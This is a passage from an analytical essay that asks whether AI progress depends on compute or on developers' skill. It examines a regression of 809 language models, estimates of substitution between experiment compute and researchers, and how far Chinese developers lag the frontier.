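Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, compared with 2.53 for the experiments in Barnett's list. The gap between the scale at which researchers discover a technique and the scale at which a company needs it to work has therefore been growing.

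Checking a technique mostly takes compute, but a team with good judgement can make do with smaller checks. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight old V100 chips. That was enough to see that the Transformer's advantage was growing, but not to get a reliable figure for it. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on one run has to choose between trusting such an extrapolation and paying for a larger test.

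Techniques also interfere with each other. Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested and gained a factor of 7.9 over the LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7. So a newcomer can't predict the combined gain from 36 papers by multiplying their separate gains. Testing every pair would take 630 runs, which Hugging Face avoids by adding one change at a time. Some interactions are weak enough to ignore. In Patel and Han's experiments, adding the separate effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a team could work on the two separately. Knowing which changes to test together saves a great deal of compute, and this knowledge probably comes from experience training models.

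Researchers also have to choose which published ideas to trust. Barnett's list contains only techniques that Meta and DeepSeek had already picked, and a researcher in 2019 had no such list. The published evidence was often misleading. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple method of adjusting parameters, was much worse than the popular Adam method for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found only a very small difference with the right settings. An idea can look good in a paper because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

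Forethought, a research organisation, argues that more compute makes this choice easier. If a technique's advantage grows with scale, then in a large enough experiment even a bad implementation beats a well-tuned baseline, so researchers need less judgement to spot the advantage. That is convincing for something like the Transformer, but it doesn't help with the many changes whose gain stays below a factor of 2 at every size, because poor tuning can hide their benefit or create a false one. Getting those right still takes either many careful runs or people who know what good settings look like.

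Once a developer publishes its recipe, followers can skip much of this selection. But Barnett lists only five of the 36 techniques for both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, partly because he relied on what each report cited. A follower who wants to combine the best techniques from both models still has to run the tests.

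## 809 language models: how much of performance depends on the developer

Barnett's list covers only published techniques. Unpublished ones should still affect models' scores, because a developer with better methods gets a higher score from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They conclude that some developers get far more out of their compute than others, but that compute mostly explains the scores of the very best models.

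### The sample

The team measured performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with a correction for lucky guesses. Most scores come from a leaderboard for open models that Hugging Face ran until March 2025. The team estimated the compute of each training run with this formula:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For 16 models whose developers keep these numbers secret, the team used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. It also repeated the analysis without those models and found similar patterns.

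The sample contains less independent information than its size suggests. Only 122 of the models come from the ten developers the team treats as major. The token counts cover 211 base models, which underlie 770 models on the leaderboard because many entries are fine-tuned versions of someone else's model. A hobbyist who fine-tunes one of Meta's Llama models is recorded as having used Meta's compute.

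### From scores to compute factors

The team fitted this equation, in which y is the score and C is the training compute:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at a score of 50% and about 1.4 at 80%. Scores flatten out near 0% and 100%, and converting them to log-odds removes most of that bend, so a straight line fits better. The team estimated β at 0.789, so ten times the compute raises a model's score from 50% to 69%.

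The period effect represents progress shared by the whole field and has one value for each of three release periods. The developer effect has one value for each company and measures how far its models score above those of small developers after adjusting for compute and release date. The model effect is whatever remains.

An effect in log-odds is hard to picture, so the team converts it into the extra compute that would raise the score equally:

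compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ β)

For the latest period, the effect is 0.692, so the factor is 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789), or about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from late 2024.

The table's first column gives each developer's factor relative to small developers. The second and third columns compare developers with DeepSeek, and the third uses only the larger half of the major developers' models. All the factors are derived from the team's published coefficients, except those for Microsoft and DeepSeek in the first column.

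| Developer | Against small developers | Against DeepSeek, all models | Against DeepSeek, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 27 | 0.000006 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 27 | 1.3 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 10 | 0.6 |
| xAI | 13 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen | 7 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Google | 6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 5 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1 | 1 |

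The ranking changes almost completely between the last two columns. Nvidia goes from first to last with an implausible factor, probably because of one or two odd models. The margins of error are also very wide for the companies that matter most. OpenAI's factor of 10 could be anything from 0.2 to about 550, so we can't tell from the data whether OpenAI uses compute better than a small developer does. The same is true of Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

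### One score, three developers

Take a score of 50% and a release between July 2024 and March 2025. The log-odds are then zero, and the equation rearranges to:

log10(C) = (21.10 − 0.692 − developer effect) ÷ 0.789

A small developer, whose effect is zero by definition, needs 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $165 million at the same prices as before. DeepSeek, with an effect of 0.282, needs 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $72 million. Microsoft, with an effect of 1.407, needs 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $2.7 million, which is 98% less than the small developer.

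These factors are large partly because scores rise slowly with compute. Microsoft's advantage of 1.407 in log-odds is about the difference between scoring 50% and 80% on the test, and the increase in compute it is equivalent to depends on β. Mertens and colleagues also estimated β separately for the major developers' smaller and larger models, and got 1.096 and 0.467. Microsoft's advantage would be equivalent to 19 times as much compute with the higher value and about 1,000 times as much with the lower one.

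### How much each factor explains

The team added compute, period and developer to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much more of the variation in scores each one explained. Over all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, the developer about 14% and the period about 7%. Model effects account for the other 47%. In the narrower samples, the developer's share reaches 34%.

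The shares depend on which models are in the sample. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, and compute would explain much less in a group of models of similar size. The 14% is therefore not a general measure of how much the developer matters.

Almost all the shared progress falls between the period ending in September 2023 and the next. The estimate for the final nine months is no higher than for the previous nine. A year without progress seems unlikely, so the factor of 7.5 is probably a rough estimate. Among major developers alone, the factor is only about 2.2 and could be due to chance. Much of the 7.5 may be spillover, since small developers had better open models to fine-tune each year.

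Efficiency varies more among models from the same developer than between developers. After allowing for compute, period and developer, the team found that models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The largest gap between any two of the ten major developers is 27-fold. Knowing the developer therefore doesn't tell you much about how efficient its next model will be, which counts somewhat against the idea of a stable skill that belongs to the organisation.

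### The frontier result

In their best-known result, Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top-scoring model of the earliest period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top-scoring model of the latest. They summarise this as 80% to 90%. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported the study as showing that improvement comes from computing power "rather than secret proprietary techniques". *3 Questions* (2026), a notice from the team's own institute, MIT FutureTech, gives a more careful account, adding that company-specific methods matter considerably more away from the frontier.

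The percentages are weaker than they look because they depend on where the compute count starts. Compute enters the equation as a logarithm, which has no natural zero. Starting at 10^18 FLOP reproduces the published figures, while starting at 10^21 FLOP gives 62% and 84%.

Comparing the two models avoids this problem. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The estimated contributions were +2.9 from compute (more than the whole rise), +0.7 from shared progress, +0.3 from the developer and −1.3 from the model effect.

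But the compute figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP, is one of the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and is almost certainly too high. Even the largest cluster in Epoch AI's estimate, running at peak speed for the longest duration in that estimate, would do only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about a third of the LifeArchitect.ai figure. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges, at 25% utilisation, gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. With this lower figure and β unchanged, compute would contribute about 1.9 of the 2.5.

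The FLOP count for DeepSeek-V3, the top model when the team leaves out the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, has a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the formula should include only the active parameters, those used to process a given token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on Microsoft's reasoning model, lists a later version of the DeepSeek model with 37 billion active parameters out of 685 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the team's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches a calculation that uses all the parameters, about 18 times the active number.

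Compute contributes 1.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 with the published figure, but about 0.5 if only active parameters are counted. The team's table for the second version gives a total of 2.5, but its four entries add up to 1.2, so the table contains at least one mistake. Correcting the compute figures would also change β, probably upwards, which would raise compute's contribution somewhat. Still, DeepSeek-V3, the most efficient open model of its time, seems to owe most of its lead over Llama 2 to better methods and data, and the 80% to 90% figure is unreliable.

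### What a developer effect contains

The same overcount lowers DeepSeek's own factor. If all its models in the sample were off by as much as V3, its factor would be about 41 instead of 2.3. Some of them are ordinary models without this problem, so the true figure is probably in between.

Nvidia's factor has the opposite error. The smallest model from a major developer to reach a score of 15% is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4 FLOP. Dividing that by 6 × 4 billion parameters gives about 100 billion tokens, while Hugging Face needed 11 trillion for its 3-billion model. Nvidia needed so few because it made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training what was left on that model's outputs. The count leaves out the larger model's compute. This also undermines the team's finding that the compute needed for a 15% score fell 50-fold, because Minitron is the end point of that comparison.

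The same problem probably affects Microsoft's factor of 60.5, though less severely. Its models in these years were mostly the Phi family, small models trained partly on text written by larger ones. Graphcore, a chip company, describes Phi-4 as an example of "spending compute in the data-generation process", and the formula leaves that compute out. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter. If a model with 100 times as many parameters wrote a tenth of the training text, writing that tenth would take 3.3 times as much compute as training the smaller model. Counting it would cut Microsoft's factor from 60.5 to about 14.

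The remaining advantage could also come from the larger model, since good explanations written by a stronger model contain some of what it learned in training. Microsoft's lead over DeepSeek is about 20-fold among smaller models and 1.3-fold among larger ones, as we would expect if a bigger model had helped. But Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" as part of the developer effect, so we can't use their data to separate this help from skill. Distillation probably explains much of Microsoft's figure, but nobody has shown how much.

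The lead may also disappear with size because some developers may have tuned their data for small models, which could make them look very efficient at that size and ordinary above it. Microsoft AI found that a data mixture heavy in scientific text did better on science than another mixture in small models, but worse in a model with 23 billion active parameters. It suspects the cause was two sources of good but repetitive text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other.

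The company label can also hide large differences. A single effect for Microsoft would average two groups with opposite methods. Microsoft AI is separate from the group behind Phi, and it refuses to use synthetic text in pre-training or to distil other companies' models. Its 23-billion model beat DeepSeek's base model on four private tests with 62% of the active parameters, but it trained on about twice as many tokens and so used roughly a quarter more compute.

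Microsoft AI warns that MMLU-Pro, the test used here, is designed for models that can already answer multiple-choice questions, an ability that usually appears only at surprisingly large scale in pre-training. Text written like a textbook with exercises could teach a small model the format early. The company also found that nearly every public benchmark appears on GitHub many times, usually with solutions, and that its own filters remove many but not all of the leaked questions.

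The gap between one developer's more and less efficient models depends on the test. It was 41-fold on MMLU-Pro and 186-fold on the team's second benchmark, a set of hard mathematics problems. If these factors measured general skill at training, they should be similar on both. The team suggests that some developers targeted mathematics in particular.

Other errors understate skill. The developer effect is constant over the two and a half years, so anything a team learned through practice in that time ends up in the model effects, and that learning is what defenders of the skill claim care about. The factors also leave out engineering that gets more FLOP out of each chip. In one of Microsoft AI's comparisons, a design that was 3% better per FLOP was 18% worse per hour of training on the company's software.

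### Why the study cannot settle the dispute

The formula counts the compute used in the final training run but not in experiments, and the compute claim is about experiments. Suppose Microsoft had methods worth a factor of 60. It could have found them through thousands of small runs, as expected under the compute claim, or through unusually good researchers, as expected under the skill claim, and the developer effect would be the same. The frontier result doesn't distinguish between the two claims either, because both sides accept that a larger final run makes a better model.

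The experiments missing from the data can use as much compute as the final run. To choose its data mixture, Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models with between 760 million and 4 billion active parameters. If 3,000 of them had 2 billion parameters and were trained on 100 tokens per parameter, they used 7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the 6.2 × 10^24 of the pre-training run that followed. In a regression that includes only final runs, the resulting gain would be attributed to Microsoft's secret know-how.

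The sample also ends before most reasoning models, which developers train with a lot of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The team excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. When it added them, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on scale. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens would miss even more compute today, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that had under four weeks of pre-training on 6,144 chips, then four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500. The reinforcement learning used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as the pre-training.

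### A direct test

Published responses to the study so far seem to be mostly press coverage, and nobody appears to have re-estimated the developer effects. But companies already have a better measure of efficiency than benchmark scores. Microsoft AI trains its current design at several sizes to calculate the compute-equivalent gain of each new design, as Sanderson and colleagues did for single techniques. Reflection AI uses the same measure and treats any change below 5% as noise.

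Gains measured this way are much smaller than the factors in the regression. According to Arize, a software company that summarised Microsoft AI's report, four generations of the design together gained 69%, a factor of 1.7. That is one team's progress on architecture over a fairly short time, so it doesn't show how far apart two companies are, but it does suggest that a factor of 60 includes a lot besides better design.

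A direct test would be to train several developers' recipes at the same sizes with the same software, counting the compute used to generate any synthetic text, and measure the loss on text that none of them had trained on. This would give each developer a factor free of benchmark tuning and guesses about model size. Each factor could then be compared with the total experiment compute the developer had used by the time it developed the recipe. If developers with equal experiment compute had about equal factors, that would strongly support the compute claim. Any remaining gap would be an upper limit on the role of skill, since it would also include the effects of luck and access to private data.

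The recipes are mostly secret, and there are few figures for experiment compute. Denain and Wu analysed spending at three companies, but only OpenAI is among the ten major developers in the regression, and the estimate of its spending covers a single year.

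## Four laboratories: whether compute can stand in for researchers

The way a developer divides its budget between chips and staff is a clue to whether it found its methods through more experiments or through better people, which test scores can't show. When compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can replace researchers with experiments should buy much more compute per employee, while one that can't should hardly change that ratio.

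Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this idea to OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years 2014 to 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without extra chips. They sought to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which also matters for a newcomer that has the chips but lacks the researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter".

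### The production function

A production function is a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. Here the output is progress in training methods:

progress = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the methods a company already has, and φ determines whether better methods make the next improvement easier or harder to find. θ is a constant for productivity. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. F is effective research, which combines the two inputs:

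F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is experiment compute, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company uses σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company spends a larger share of its budget on whichever gets cheaper. When σ is below 1, they are complements. When σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

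### Two estimates

Whitfill and Wu compared each company's compute per employee with its wages relative to the price of compute, allowing for fixed differences between companies. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They then considered that raw FLOP might be the wrong input, since checks at large scale become more expensive as models grow. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

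E = x × K ÷ T

T is the compute of the final training run, and x is the gain from testing at smaller sizes. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, x is 1,000. With E as the input, the estimated elasticity σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

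The two versions differ because the price of compute fell while the price of an experiment rose. If a FLOP costs half as much but the final run needs four times as many, a full-size experiment costs twice as much. Over the decade, compute got cheaper relative to wages and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace people. But experiments near the frontier became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share on them, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

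Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, says the crux is whether key improvements carry over from small models to large ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed.

### Ten times the compute

Suppose a company starts with one unit each of compute and researchers, weighted equally, so F is 1. It then gets ten times the compute but keeps the same staff. At σ = 2.58, ρ is 0.613, and 10^0.613 is 4.10. The average of 4.10 and 1 is 2.55, so effective research rises to 2.55^(1/0.613), or about 4.6 times its starting level. At σ = 0, F equals the smaller of the two inputs and stays at 1.

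The table repeats the calculation for other values. The last column gives the compute a developer with a tenth of a rival's staff would need to match the rival's effective research. Forethought uses 0.83 as an illustrative value.

| σ | Effective research with 10 times the compute | With 100 times | Compute needed with a tenth of the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 2.5 times the rival's |
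| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 81 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | No amount is enough |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No amount is enough |

If σ is 2.58, the compute claim is nearly right, since a newcomer with few researchers can catch up by buying two and a half times as many chips. If σ is 0.5 or lower, the newcomer can't catch up at all without hiring. A low σ is equally a problem for a developer with strong staff and few chips, because its people can't make up for the missing experiments.

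In the second version of the model, a newcomer can also run ten times as many near-frontier experiments on the same chips by training a model a tenth as large. In this version, x also depends partly on skill, because a team that knows which small tests to trust gets more experiments out of each chip.

Neither version tests the skill claim directly. Whitfill and Wu treat all staff as alike, so a company with ten mediocre researchers has the same L as one with ten excellent ones. They also estimate σ from the mix of inputs alone, so θ drops out of the calculation. If one company makes twice as much progress as another with identical chips and staff, the regression can't detect the difference, which defenders of the skill claim attribute to judgement and organisation. Knowing σ would still help, because people who can push the frontier are scarce. Scher puts their number at thousands to tens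 of thousands worldwide, so a newcomer can't hire as many as it wants.

### The missing data on experiments

The estimates use only 27 data points, one per company per year, and most come from DeepMind and OpenAI. (The years that Whitfill and Wu list for each company add up to 25.) They took pay figures from financial statements for DeepMind until 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest. Their headcounts include operations and product staff, which does no harm if the share of researchers stayed constant. That is doubtful for OpenAI, which was a nonprofit in 2016 and was selling ChatGPT by 2024.

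The estimates of experiment compute are the weakest part of the data. Companies don't publish this figure, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that, at every company in every year, experiments used a third as much compute as training the released models. That ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024 and matches OpenAI's investor documents.

Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI is $9.40 of other development compute per dollar of final runs, 28 times the ratio Whitfill and Wu used. Definitions explain most of the gap, because Whitfill and Wu applied their ratio to final runs alone, while OpenAI's "training" category appears to be much broader.

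Replacing a third with 9.4 everywhere wouldn't change either estimate of σ, because multiplying all the compute figures by the same number changes only the regression's constant. The estimates would be biased if the ratio changed over time, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The assumption weakens the second estimate the most. If experiments always use a third of the compute of the final run, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data can't show how easily researchers can replace experiments. Training compute is on both sides of the regression and cancels out. The −0.10 then means only that, at a given model size, headcount rose by 0.10% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The estimate is hardly evidence that experiments and researchers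 are complements.

The 2.58 estimate has a related weakness. Because experiment compute is only a fraction of training compute, the estimate mostly reflects final runs growing while chips got cheaper. Companies may have trained larger models for reasons unrelated to replacing researchers, such as getting more money from investors or learning that larger models work better.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways, and the first estimate changed considerably. With data from 2020 onwards it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could be below 1. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it was 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, but a value below 1 would make compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes. Companies seem to have bought much more compute per person as it got cheaper, by an amount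 consistent with anything from weak complements to strong substitutes.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call these findings "inconclusive". Whitfill and Wu are among the paper's nine authors, so they share this assessment. In an Epoch AI essay, Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions in the wider debate as "shakier than most people realize" and argue for experiments.

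### Better ways to measure it

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, and a cheaper version would use AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

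The survey would need very precise answers. With equal weights, doubling the compute raises effective research by 47% if σ is 2.58 and by 41% if σ is 1, and few managers could tell these apart. Asking about ten times the compute would separate the two values of σ better, since effective research would rise 4.6-fold or 3.2-fold, but hardly any manager has seen compute increase tenfold while the staff stayed the same.

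Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Such fast hiring also hints that these companies could not easily replace people with chips. But the staff figures again include employees who do no research, and a company with plenty of money may hire quickly for other reasons.

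If AI agents can do research, a developer can also use compute in place of researchers' labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. They also describe a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results come from a single run, so the comparison is rough. Chan and colleagues also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

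Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how much AI would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, Cunningham and Whitfill call that calibration "very loose".

### What researchers say

Researchers' accounts are less precise than a regression, but researchers know what their teams lack. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". The magazine concludes that computing power, not the supply of researchers, holds back AI companies.

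The guess is close to the 4.6 in the worked example, but it doesn't show that σ is 2.58, because the formula also gives a fivefold increase with σ = 1 and a weight of 70% on compute (10^0.7 is about 5). The guess is evidence against a σ near zero, at which extra compute would have added nothing. But if the researcher assumed that the final models would also grow tenfold, it isn't evidence against that either, because the number of near-frontier experiments would stay the same.

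For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. But 15 interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. One interviewee from a leading company called human time a "very key constraint on progress".

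The interviewees' views are close to the two claims about know-how. One professor described AI research as "essentially a humongous search" through design decisions and said an AI could carry it out with enough compute. A doctoral student said, in effect, that most ideas are mediocre and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the few that matter enormously. However, Field and colleagues asked what might limit AI systems that do research, not what limits human teams today. Of the 182 researchers they invited, only 25 took part.

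Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, think progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. The production function also predicts a dramatic slowdown at every value of σ in the table. With equal weights and unchanged compute, effective research would fall to 46% of its former level at σ = 2.58, 32% at σ = 1, and 10% at σ = 0.

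Researchers at leading companies also describe the shortage they see at their own employers. Those companies have already hired strong teams, so chips may well be the most useful thing to buy next. A newcomer with a full data centre but only a handful of experienced people has the opposite shortage, and its managers might say they need researchers more than chips.

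## Chinese developers: keeping near the frontier with a tenth of the compute

Chinese developers have strong teams but few chips by American standards. Most estimates put their models less than one year behind the frontier, whereas they should be years behind if compute were necessary for know-how.

### The gap and the lag

Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek does not publish accounts.

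Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Most leading Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download their parameters, so figures for open models largely describe Chinese ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

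That test is lenient. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the rounds. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data therefore support lag estimates from four to about eight months.

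Two government bodies have made their own estimates. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, gives its estimate in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the same model on hacking tasks. The newest figure, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and also covers hacking.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
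|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026, general ability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), general ability | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All of these may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which developers cannot train for, as on public ones. CAISI's results fit this. On a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 81%. On CAISI's private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 78%.

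By contrast, El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes China as closing the gap fast. Its example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and which nearly matched Anthropic's best model at a fraction of the cost. The magazine had seven models each build a website for a fictional coffee shop. Kimi K3 did it for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99, but these are the prices customers pay, not what the models cost to develop. The task was also too easy to show which model was ahead, because most of them built a site that worked perfectly.

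### Twenty-four years of experiments

Based on the figures in Denain and Wu, Z.ai spent about $190 million in a year on development compute, excluding final training runs, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024. At that rate, Z.ai would need about 24 years to repeat OpenAI's 2024 experiments. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out. A follower that keeps a constant lag has to learn in a year roughly what the leader learned in a year, so Z.ai cannot be repeating OpenAI's experiments.

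The 24-year figure is only a rough illustration. If cheaper chips let Z.ai's money buy 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before, matching OpenAI's total would take between seven and eight years. If Z.ai also doubled its budget every year, it would take a little over three. OpenAI's total is an estimate based on investor documents, and it includes work that Z.ai has no reason to repeat, such as research on video and unreleased models. Even so, three years is much longer than the lag.

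Much of the difference comes from the size of the models, since OpenAI spent about 18 times as much on final runs as Z.ai. Running OpenAI's experiments at an eighteenth of the size would have cost about $250 million, and Z.ai spent three-quarters of that on its own. So Z.ai saved mostly by training small models, and saved little by skipping experiments, at least relative to the size of its models. This doesn't explain how small models come so close to large ones.

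Z.ai and the others need less compute partly because they arrive later. In the talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Dario Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year as methods improve. A developer six months behind therefore needs about half the compute. Epoch AI's compute estimates for some models can test how much this explains. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on the index after about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150 after a speculative 6.6 × 10^25, over 11 times as much. Amodei's rate accounts for a factor of 1.9 over those months, which leaves a factor of about 6 unexplained. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out nine months after Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and beat it with an eighth of the compute, which leaves a factor of a little under 3 unexplained.

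### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The most famous case of a cheap model is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. Its technical report estimates that the official training run cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. According to the report, this excludes earlier research and ablations on the model's design, algorithms and data, but the figure is popularly repeated as what DeepSeek spent to match American companies.

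The figure is believable for what it covers. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so DeepSeek's chips would have run at a normal 22% to 33% of their peak speed, depending on the number format. If DeepSeek spent between $3.40 (MiniMax's ratio) and $9.40 (OpenAI's) on other development compute for every dollar it spent on final runs, the whole project cost roughly $25 million to $58 million in compute.

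Amodei's estimate is much higher. He said that DeepSeek had spent a few million on the model but "billions on all the R&D and effort around the model", as American companies had, and that its costs were "not out of line". If all those billions had gone on research for V3, the final run would be well under 1% of the total, a far smaller share than at any company with known figures. He was probably including the purchase of chips that DeepSeek would use for years and for many models. He also described its stock of chips as "roughly on par", but shortly afterwards referred to its "relatively small amount of compute". Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls, and DeepSeek has not published the figures that would show how much it spent. His main point doesn't depend on the billions. Costs fall fourfold each year, so somebody was bound to train a model like V3 cheaply around then, and DeepSeek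 did it after a good deal of unreported research.

### Better ideas

One of the three ways Epoch AI lists for keeping up with less compute is having better ideas, and DeepSeek has had good ones. Its multi-head latent attention compresses the information a model stores about earlier tokens, and its GRPO method simplifies reinforcement learning by scoring several attempts at a problem against each other. Scarce compute may also encourage developers to take risks, because a failed small training run wastes less compute than a failed huge one.

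In a 2024 interview with the Chinese publication Waves, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage against a disruptive technology. He said the company's lasting advantage was its team, which accumulates know-how and builds an organisation that can innovate. Liang makes the skill claim from experience, although a company that publishes its methods has little else to call an advantage. In the same interview, he said DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money, so he evidently didn't think that a good team could do without compute.

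The evidence that Chinese teams have better people is weak. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. Qian puts pay at Chinese laboratories at about an eighth of American levels. Epoch AI's figures for early-career researchers suggest about half, so the pay gap may be largest for senior staff. Qian also points out that a shortage of chips makes Chinese companies less attractive to researchers, who have less freedom to experiment. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Google, not their poorer rivals, produced the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. It thinks companies with more compute are more likely to find new methods faster, partly because some methods help more in larger runs.

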